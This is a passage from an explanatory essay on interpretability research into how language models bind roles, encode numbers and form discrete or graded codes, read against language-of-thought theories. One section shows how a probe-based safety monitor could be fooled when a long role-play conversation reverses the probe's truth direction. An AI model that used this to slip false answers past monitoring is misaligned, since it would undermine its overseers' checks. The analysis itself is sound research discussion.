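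An edit might still work by changing a word's position in the sequence and not its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers compared edits that make the same change to the word order but different changes to the grammar. Consider two sentences that GPT-OSS might output:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

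In both sentences, moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the librarian is the object in one and part of a phrase describing the object in the other. If the edits changed only word order, the edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other. For sentences like these, each edit always worked on the kind it was designed for and never on the other. The separation was weaker with relative clauses. In the least clear case, the mismatched edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, so the activations may encode a mixture of grammar and word order.

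GPT-OSS uses word positions only inside the attention step and never adds a position vector to its activations. The role vectors that these edits change must therefore have developed in training.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the activations at the word itself. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. This suggests that a word's identity is mostly encoded at its own token, while its role is spread over the sentence. Someone who looked only at the activations for *economists* could recover the word but miss most of the evidence that it was the subject.

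### Words in places the fit had never seen

Edits like these would also work on a network that had memorised a vector for every pair of word and role, so McCoy and colleagues repeated their hidden-pair test on GPT-OSS. In preliminary tests with two hidden pairs, GPT-OSS gave the right answer every time on code and on the three grammar tasks, and 94% of the time on syllogisms. It had to use vectors assembled from parts, such as a noun's vector learned from that noun in other places and a subject role learned from other nouns. This is strong evidence that the parts are separable and that GPT-OSS can use them in new combinations, at least when a researcher combines them.

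Arithmetic was the exception, with a score of 43% for two hidden pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing which of the two hidden digits went where. As with the letter lists, the cause may be a poor fit, or some activations may hold intermediate results, such as the product of two numbers, which don't belong to either digit alone. Edits to single digits did work, so GPT-OSS depends on something that distinguishes a 3 in the middle of a sum from an 8. But it is unclear whether the activations for a 3 in the middle share a part with those for a 3 at the beginning.

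### Tags for names and countries

The tasks given to GPT-OSS involved roles that a linguist or programmer could name. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied a simpler kind of binding, which links a person to a fact about them. For example, they told LLaMA-30b that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked where Bob lives. The model cannot have learned in training where this Bob lives, so its activations must link *Bob* to *Thailand*.

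Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches a matching pair of tags, which they call a binding ID, to each name and its country. The tags depend on the order of the pairs and not on the words, so any name and country that come first, such as Alice and France, get the first pair of tags. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, replacing the activation at *France* with one for another country from a different prompt should make the model place Alice in that country without changing where it places Bob, and it did. Swapping the positions of the two names, by altering how the model encodes position, made almost no difference, so the model was evidently not just pairing each name with the nearest country.

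Feng and Steinhardt then changed the tags without changing the words. If each activation is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the tag, subtracting the first country's average activation over many prompts from the second's should cancel out the words and leave the difference between the tags. They added this difference to the activation at *France* and subtracted it from the one at *Thailand*, which should swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

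| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer with the two people's homes exchanged. Swapping both sets restored the right answers because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depended on the direction of the edit and not just on disturbing the activations.

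Many vectors between or beyond the original tags also worked, so the tags do not come from a fixed list. However, the two tags in a prompt had to be far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two people. Tags taken from prompts about coloured shapes also worked fairly well on prompts about capitals. With three people, they gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals prompts and 33% for guessing.

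Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They also found a question-answering task in which a different mechanism linked the words.

### Three ways to find one answer

Order is enough to find the answer when a prompt contains two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists, with up to 20 groups of linked words, and found that models combine three ways of finding an answer. They separated the three by patching between two prompts. In a short version, the original prompt lists four people and what they love, in this order: Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea. It ends with the question "What does Tim love?" The other prompt pairs the same words differently: Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea. It ends with "What does Ann love?"

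The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains.

| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with *Ann*" | ale |
| Reflexive | "the word *pie*" | pie |

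If the activation had no influence, the answer would remain *tea*.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model encoded position only roughly there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and compensated for much of this imprecision.

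Which of the two mattered more depended on word order. *Tim* comes before *tea*, so the activation at *tea* can contain information about *Tim*, and the model can use it to go directly to *tea* when asked what Tim loves. The activation at *Tim* cannot contain information about *tea*, so the model answers "Who loves tea?" in two steps. It first identifies *Tim* as the answer at some later token, then uses this to retrieve the word from earlier in the text.

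In the reflexive mechanism, the last token holds information that the model can use to find the answer, but not yet the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a second prompt whose answer, *cod*, did not occur in the original one. Copying the last token's activation from the same layer as before did not make the model answer *cod*, but copying it from the next layer did.

They also wrote down a formula for the model's preferences. The score for the answer in group *i* is

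bell curve around the positional group + a bonus if *i* is the lexical group + a bonus if *i* is the reflexive group.

They fitted the height of each term and the width of the bell curve to the results of the edits. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for one model averaged 0.95. A rule that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position, while keeping the two bonuses, lowered the score to 0.85.

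The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the groups with 10,000 tokens of filler text, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

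### Learning to follow variables

Those models had finished training, so the experiments do not show how the mechanisms developed. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines each gave a variable a value, either directly (k = 2) or by reference to another variable (j = k). The last line asked for the value of one variable. If a program also includes w = j and asks for w, the network has to go from w to j to k to find the answer, 2, while ignoring other chains of variables.

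At first the network learned only that the answer was a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because the network answered with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. These are good guesses because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9%, regardless of the answer's position or the chain's length.

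Wu and colleagues used patching to follow the number through the fully trained network. In most programs, the number moved from one line that mentioned the relevant variable to the next over successive layers. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, handled both the second and third steps, so the network had not learned an entirely separate procedure for each step.

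The model also kept the shortcut it had learned early in training. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers often moved the number directly to the final token instead of along the chain. Training has no step that removes a special case once the model has learned a general method, whereas a programmer would probably delete it.

Wu and colleagues then looked for separate codes for variables and values, and found ten dimensions of the activations that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Copying only the number dimensions from another program had the expected effect 92.17% of the time, and copying only the name dimensions did 87.08% of the time. A variable and its value thus occupy largely separate parts of the same activation.

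### Symbols, pointers or neither

A pointer in a computer is the address of a place in memory, and following it returns whatever that place contains. The positional mechanism works most like this, since "the second pair" leads to *jam* if *jam* is there. But a computer address is exact, whereas the positional mechanism often leads to a neighbouring group. The reflexive mechanism is precise, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it a pointer, but it finds nothing when the word it needs is missing. In this respect it is more like searching a document for a word.

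Binding IDs resemble the labels *x* and *y* in algebra, because they are arbitrary and can go with any word. Unlike letters, they can be more or less alike, and the model confuses them when they are too similar. The network trained on programs comes closest to a classical symbol system, with variables, values and a reusable procedure for finding a variable's value. Gallistel and King thought a mind needed a memory that works in roughly this way. Even in this network, the same activations both store and process information, and the network skips the general procedure whenever a shortcut works.

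The mechanisms function in some ways like symbols and pointers but don't share all of their properties. Nonclassical LOT would roughly predict this, but it is not much evidence for a language of thought because, as with Greg and his job, linking *Ann* to *ale* does not require a subject and a predicate.

### Edits that use the wrong route

An edit can change a network's answer as predicted and still mislead researchers about how the network works. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe this problem for edits to a single direction in an activation and show that it also affects edits to several directions at once.

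The three-number network from the start of this section illustrates the problem. Its activation is (1, 0, 1) for *cats* and (−1, 0, −1) for *dogs*, and its answer depends on twice the second number plus the third. Suppose a researcher edits the average of the first two numbers, which looks like a code for the subject because it is 0.5 for *cats* and −0.5 for *dogs*. To give a *cats* sentence the average for *dogs*, the researcher subtracts 1 from both numbers. The activation becomes (0, −1, 1), so twice the second number plus the third is −2 + 1 = −1, and the network answers *dogs*.

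The edit works perfectly, but for the wrong reason, because it leaves alone the third number, from which the network normally gets the subject. The first number varies with the subject but has no effect. The second stays constant in ordinary use, although changing it can have an effect. The edit combines the two, using the information in the first number to push the second to a value it never normally has.

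Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under the definition that Makelov and colleagues used. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its edits. The dispute is partly about what counts as an illusion, but the example shows a danger whichever side is right. Researchers can guard against it by editing the components of a direction separately and checking whether the edited activation resembles any that the network produces on its own.

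The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction best changes the answer, since the search may find a route the network does not otherwise use. McCoy and colleagues instead fitted their vectors to GPT-OSS's activations, without regard to whether the edits would work. In the three-number network, this method would give (−2, 0, −2) as the change in activation from *cats* to *dogs*. The edit would then leave the second number at 0 and work through the third, as it should. Feng and Steinhardt's tags have the same advantage because they come from differences between average activations.

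### A map that can make anything fit

Sutter and colleagues identified a more general problem with tests of whether a network follows some algorithm. In these tests, researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, develops the theory behind such tests. If the answers always agree, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network, meaning a correct higher-level description of it.

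The test requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher uses the map to convert an activation into new coordinates, replaces the coordinates for one variable, and converts the result back. Most researchers use only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but cannot bend it. The definition of an abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, almost any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof covers edits that use values from other inputs, as patching does, and it makes five assumptions:

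- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. Because every input has its own activation, the map can give each activation whatever labels the algorithm requires. When the researcher changes a label, the map can convert the new set of labels into an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

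The earlier network with a separate entry for each of a hundred sentences shows how this can mislead. If the names and predicates are each numbered from 0 to 9, entry 47 is on for name 4 with predicate 7. A flexible map can convert entry 47 into the pair (4, 7). The researcher can then change the 4 to a 5 and use the map to convert (5, 7) back into entry 57. The network then behaves as if it had received the new sentence. Every edit of this kind succeeds, although no part of the network's activation stands for a name.

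A linear edit would show that the network has no separate code for names. The average activation for a name has 0.1 in each of that name's ten entries. Subtracting the average for name 4 and adding the average for name 5 leaves entry 47 at 0.9 and raises entry 57 only to 0.1. The swap fails because the entry for the old sentence is still the largest.

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They used texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be *Juana*. The algorithm they tested tracks the order of the names. With a flexible map, it matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. They also followed one model through training, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only after it had learned the task.

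In an experiment on a smaller network, the flexible maps failed to match one of three algorithms, probably because they were still not powerful enough. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. But the maps for the random Pythia models succeeded on examples outside their training data, so testing on such examples is not a sufficient safeguard.

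Allowing only linear maps fixes the method, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and the small networks with onion codes do not. Researchers who made this assumption would have missed the right explanation of those networks. If they had allowed any code, however, they could have "found" an explanation in random weights. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to resolve it.

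Researchers can take three precautions, however. They can commit to a specific, simple code before testing it, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion. They can check whether the same method succeeds on an untrained network. They can also hold out some combinations when fitting the map, because a map fitted without entry 57 would have no basis for converting (5, 7) into it.

The GPT-OSS experiments do well by these standards. TPRs are a narrow family of codes, and in five of the six tasks they handled combinations left out of the fit. The researchers had more freedom in choosing the roles, but the mismatched edits show that this choice had testable consequences.

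### Do the constituents do anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin held that the parts of a tensor product cannot cause anything because they are not really there. McCoy and colleagues tested this by subtracting one part and adding another, and the output changed. The result is harder to dismiss because GPT-OSS also responded correctly to the hidden pairs, which the researchers had assembled from separately learned parts. The parts predict which of the many possible changes to the individual numbers will turn *polite tourists* into *polite economists*, and this is the usual reason for treating something as a cause, though Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that only the numbers are causes. The case is weaker for arithmetic, where the edits worked but the test with hidden pairs failed.

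Klein's claim that language models only represent structure is harder to assess. Klein doubted that each position in a text could carry the whole structure up to that point, but in the roles that best fitted GPT-OSS, each position does almost exactly this, at least for short sentences and programs. The edits also show that the model's answers depend on grammatical roles, and that the same kinds of edit work for many different words. But Klein holds that a format depends on the operations a system performs, and overwriting activations reveals little about those operations. The prompts were also explicit requests for grammatical changes, so it remains to be tested whether GPT-OSS relies on the same structure when it is simply continuing a story.

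Structured processing would not necessarily be reasoning either. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory that inferences follow formal rules, such as the one that leads from *F(X)* and *if F(X), then G(X)* to *G(X)*. A system can have such a rule and often break it, so GPT-OSS's errors on syllogisms would not be decisive evidence that it lacks one. But the rule has to connect one thought to another, and the experiments show only that the structure of a prompt affects the answer. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, think purely by association. To test this, researchers would need to edit the structure of a conclusion the model had reached itself and see whether its next conclusion changed to match.

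## Whether the codes are graded or made of digits

When McCoy and colleagues moved *polite* from one noun to another, they replaced its old role completely. A more direct test of whether the code is made of digits is to change an activation gradually and see whether the model's behaviour changes gradually too, or holds steady and then jumps.

### Flat regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this test on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. They recorded the activation at the last word of each prompt after the first layer, *A* and *B*, and then gave the model 50 mixtures of the form

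A + α(B − A),

with α rising evenly from 0 to 1. At each step they measured how far the model's final activation had moved from its starting point.

The output barely changed at first, then shifted abruptly around the middle and stayed nearly constant up to *B*. The scores for the two likeliest next words, "quiet" and "a", changed in the same way, so the jump was not an artefact of looking only at the model's top choice. The median over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts showed the same pattern. The jumps were sharper in larger models and in models further along in training. In models with random weights the change was nearly even, so the flat regions come from training.

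Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the effect earlier that year in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), they rotated real activations in random directions, and the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they rotated artificial activations with the same average and spread, the predictions began to change immediately.

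Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the flat regions correct errors. If a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions, the features interfere with each other, and later layers need to ignore the resulting noise. But Heimersheim and Mendel also warn that there may be a trivial explanation, since the experiment feeds the model activations it would never produce itself.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus remained when they froze the output of the attention steps, but disappeared when they froze the small networks that transform each position separately.

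A made-up rule shows how a series of graded steps can have this effect. Suppose an activation lies a fraction *x* of the way from *A* to *B*, and each layer changes *x* to 3x² − 2x³. A starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.005 after four, while 0.6 becomes 0.65, 0.72 and 0.90 after the same numbers of layers. A long enough series of layers nearly sorts the activation into *A* or *B*, though no single layer does. In a computer chip, by contrast, a single logic gate corrects most of the drift in a voltage.

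### Digits or only categories

Flat regions are some evidence of the reliable sorting that a digital code requires. But they are weak evidence of digits because nondigital systems can also sort things into categories, as Piccinini points out.

The experiments also contain evidence against digits. Janiak and colleagues compared "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" with the same sentence ending in "dust". The smallest model's output changed at a nearly constant rate between the two activations, with no jump, so they conclude that both probably lie in the same region. If so, the difference between *mist* and *dust* is graded variation inside a region, and the region can't be a digit that stands for either word. In larger models the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, perhaps because these models make finer distinctions. Finer regions would be closer to a vocabulary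 of digits.

Each region is also a region of the whole activation at the last token, which reflects everything the model has read and helps determine what it predicts next. A mental sentence in digits would need separate regions for its subject, verb and object, each able to change without the others. None of these experiments moved one constituent while holding the rest fixed. Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding tags comes closest, and it found that tags still worked at many points between the original ones. A direct test could use the vectors that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS to move the subject of a sentence from *cats* to *dogs* in small steps.

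Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether a model has separate thresholds for separate concepts. They built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender by averaging the differences between matched prompts, like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed an activation towards one concept, another, or a mixture of the two, and measured how far they could push it before the output changed by a set amount.

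Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of push in the two directions, scaled so that either alone leaves the plateau at 1. The researchers fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If only the overall size of the push matters, *p* is 2 and the boundary is a quarter circle. If each concept has its own independent threshold, as one would expect if each were a digit, *p* is infinite and the boundary is a square. An equal mixture must then be 41% longer than a push towards one concept, because neither part reaches its threshold until the total length is √2.

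For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, *p* was 2.40. The average over 318 pairs of concepts was 2.42, compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for random directions and other controls. The concepts gave similar values in five other models. The model therefore responds differently to these directions than to the controls. But by the formula, a *p* of 2.40 means an equal mixture has to go only about 6% further, so the shape is much closer to a circle than to a square.

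The true exponent may be higher. In a small artificial network whose features they knew exactly, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents between 3 and 3.4. The values fell to 2.3–2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from the true ones, and directions built from prompts are presumably tilted too. But even with an exponent of 3.4, a mixture would have to go only 15% further, so the thresholds would still be far from independent.

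In an earlier result of this kind, Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) developed a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim then added a note that this baseline might explain most of the difference. The 2026 study includes a stricter control that uses directions built from differences between randomly paired activations, which gave an exponent of 2.05.

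### Numbers, digit by digit

Numbers are a good test case because they stand for quantities that vary in size, but people write them in a digital code. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the form of its input doesn't show that 407 and 507 share two digits. If its activations represent the digits separately, the model learned to do that in training.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the model's mistakes in arithmetic. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last. Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, was larger. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units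 differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, whereas a system that compared sizes should make the fewest errors on the hundreds.

They then trained probes to place each digit on a circle. The digit *t* goes to the point

(cos 36t°, sin 36t°),

so 0 is at 0 degrees, 1 at 36, 5 at 180, and 9 lies next to 0. On numbers held out of the training data, the probes recovered every digit correctly about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the accuracy was no more than about 20%. Treating the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 worked less than 1% of the time.

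Intervening on the circles worked less well. Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 in 375, for example, should change the number to 325. The model gave the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, though about half the answers came close. An edit that treated the number as a position on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. They conclude that the circles matter but may not be the only code for numbers, or that some information had already been passed on by the layer they edited.

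### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the code differently. They studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that each number's activation fits a combination of a straight line and four circles. The position on the line grows with the number, while the positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

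To test whether the models use this helix, researchers replaced the activation for a number with the helix's approximation of it, which depends on just nine values. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the score of the correct sum by up to 8.34 points, and the helix raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

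They propose that the models add numbers by rotating around the circles, like the hands of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, 4 is at 144 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle that repeats every 100, 4 and 8 are at 14.4 and 28.8 degrees, and their sum, 43.2 degrees, is the position of 12. Unlike written arithmetic, this method doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

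Both studies find a circle for the units digit. They disagree about the tens, as the table shows.

| Number | Angle if the circle holds only the tens digit | Angle on a circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 108° | 108° |
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° |
| 40 | 144° | 144° |

A circle that holds only the tens digit stays at the same point from 30 to 39 and jumps to the next at 40, whereas a circle of 100 moves a little with each number, so 39 is already close to 40.

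Levy and Geva's probe can't distinguish between these codes. A linear probe can rotate a circle, and if it turns the circle of 100 back by 16.2 degrees, 30 lands at 91.8 degrees, 39 at 124.2 and 40 at 127.8. Dividing each angle by 36 and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 3, 3 and 4, the correct tens digits. So a probe could read every tens digit correctly from a code that has no separate tens digit, and the jumps from one digit to the next would come from the rounding.

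The errors in addition don't settle the question either. If the circle of 10 is accurate and a longer circle is slightly off, the answer will have the right last digit and a wrong digit further left, just as it would in a digital code with one misread digit. The probe's errors would be more informative. On a smooth circle, noise should often make the probe read the 3 in 39 as a 4, but rarely the 3 in 35. If the digits are coded separately, the two errors should be equally common.

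Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use a helix because it is more accurate than a straight line, much as people add with written decimals instead of a slide rule. Levy and Geva similarly point out that a 1% error can turn 120 into 121 on a number line, but is too small to turn one digit into another. Both explanations depend on the model rounding off small errors, which would make the code digital. Neither study moved a number slightly around its circle to see whether the model rounds off the change.

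### Continuous positions, discrete contents

A circular code for one digit can be both continuous and discrete. The activations can in principle take any angle, so what carries the information, which philosophers call the vehicle, is continuous. The contents are discrete because only ten of the angles stand for digits. Whether an angle of 160 degrees counts as a slightly inaccurate 4 or as something between 4 and 5 depends on how later layers use it.

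The circle also makes some digits more alike than others. On the circle, 3 is closer to 4 than to 8, which is not true of written numerals. When Levy and Geva's edits missed the target answer, they often missed by one, which fits the circle. Such graded similarity is typical of nondigital codes, but a code can have it and still be digital if the system reliably corrects small deviations.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like codes of this sort in six models as they read ordinary sentences, not just sums. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number's size explains 55–63% of the variation in how much activations differ between numbers, while the number of digits explains 8–15%. Models therefore seem to represent approximate size alongside the circles. But the number of digits doesn't identify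 the digits themselves, so it is a poor measure of Levy and Geva's code. Whatever explains most of the variation also may not be what the model uses to add.

Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" by adding 6 and 4 on circles based on tens, even though there are twelve months. It is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but it is right only 36.3% of the time across sums up to 96. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained the model to place numbers closer to their ideal positions on these circles, without telling it whether its answers were right. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers.

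When Todd and colleagues copied just the sharpened circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%, which suggests that blurred circles were not the main reason it failed. Later layers may already have ignored the blur, as they would in a digital code, or they may take their information from other parts of the activation, which the training had also changed. The second explanation has more support, because copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

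### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a model tracks the number of characters in the current line, which isn't written anywhere in the text. Many documents have lines of limited length, and a model that continues one has to predict where the next line break comes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well. It has to compare its character count with the length of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In one example, with a limit of about 50 characters and 42 already used, the word "tin" fits and "aluminum" does not.

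Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count very well, explaining 98.5% of its variation, because the count can be read from position along a single direction. The probe doesn't detect how the curve bends in the other dimensions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

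The turns help the curve keep 150 counts apart using only a few dimensions. A straight line would crowd the counts together, and giving each count its own dimension would take up too much of the activation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line length at a certain offset. The match is then strongest when the line has a certain number of characters left.

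Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the count with ten discrete features from a tool much like a sparse autoencoder. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. They compare the features to place cells, the neurons that Kazanina and Poeppel proposed as the symbols of a language of thought. But the features overlap, and their strength rises and falls smoothly, so a count of 50 appears as a blend of two or three features. Separate probes for each count were typically off by about five characters, which also suggests that neighbouring counts have similar codes.

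The features are therefore categories but not digits. They divide the curve into regions, which helps researchers locate positions on it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, only in the curve's six dimensions, the model changed its prediction about the line break. The model uses the position on the curve, whether researchers describe it with features or with the curve itself.

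### When a concept's direction seems to change

A digit should mean the same thing wherever it occurs, and so should the direction found by a probe if researchers want to train the probe once and reuse it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this with directions for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers filled in, and trained a probe on the activations at "Yes" and "No" to separate true answers from false ones.

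The probe worked well on new questions at the start of a conversation. When the model was told that it was "opposite day" and shown a few reversed answers, the probe's output reversed too, so it had probably detected the kind of answer the model was expected to give. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a direction that still worked in this test.

Even the improved probe failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. On questions about the topic of conversation, the probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, it stayed about as accurate as before. Most of the conversations were scripts that Gemma had not written,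 but one that it did write had a similar effect.

Suppose a safety monitor blocks any answer that the probe scores below zero. At the start of a conversation, a true answer about chakras might score 2 and a false one −2, so the monitor blocks the false one. If the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the monitor blocks the true answer and allows the false one. Testing the monitor on general questions during the same conversation would not reveal the fault. Edits along a fixed direction can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found that, in some cases, the same edit had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

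It seems more likely that the researchers mislabeled the direction than that the direction for truth rotated. If it had simply reversed, the results on the general questions would have reversed too. The direction might stand for something like "true according to the role I am playing", which matches ordinary truth until the role requires a false claim. The Othello probes had a similar problem, since a direction that means *mine* looks like a direction for *black* when tested only on black's turns.

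Other results fit this reading. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, barely changed the scores. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over changed beliefs as an explanation. They tested only a few conversations, and because they measured activations after the answer was in place, they could not check whether these directions cause the model's answers.

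The reversal is therefore little evidence for or against a digital code. The word "I" is the same digital character in every email, although it refers to a different person depending on the sender. The study does show that a probe's good performance in short, neutral prompts doesn't settle what its label should be.

### Reasoning that depends on what it is about

Classical LOT explains reasoning by rules that respond only to form, so "All *A* are *B*; all *B* are *C*; so all *A* are *C*" should be equally easy whatever the letters stand for. But people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", and they sometimes reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

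Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models have the same weakness. The models were better at judging whether an argument was valid when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. They also did better on a rule-testing puzzle when the rule was realistic rather than arbitrary. Those models are several generations old, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

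Piccinini would expect such effects if thought relies on syntactic structure and many other features. But a probabilistic language of thought could be digital and still produce them, so they don't show that the code is graded. They also don't show that the structure is absent, because a purely formal process might reach the right conclusion before a later process overrules it as implausible. Researchers could test for this by looking for the valid conclusion in a model's activations just before the model gives the believable answer instead.

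Content doesn't always matter more than form. In Levy and Geva's comparisons, where the size of the numbers is the content and the digits are the form, Llama did no better when the numbers differed more in size.

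## Translating the activations of deployed models into words

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude sometimes uses the same concepts whatever human language it is working in. Anthropic took this to suggest "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", which is a larger claim than the experiment supports. Anthropic and others have since built tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary English. The activations may not be sentence-like, even though the tools describe them in sentences.

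### The same concept in several languages

The researchers translated simple sentences into several languages and ran each version through Claude 3.5 Haiku. To trace how far the processing overlapped, they compared the interpretable features that a tool much like a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activity. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the model first activated a shared concept and then produced the answer in the right language, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*. *Tracing the Thoughts of LLMs*, a summary on DAIR.AI's teaching site, reports that the number of shared features grows with model size.

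Suppose an English sentence activates 50 features, its French translation also activates 50, and 20 of the features are common to both. The two sentences activate 80 features in total, so their overlap could be measured as 20 out of 80, or 25%. This figure means little without the overlap for two unrelated sentences, because some features may respond to any noun or any full stop.

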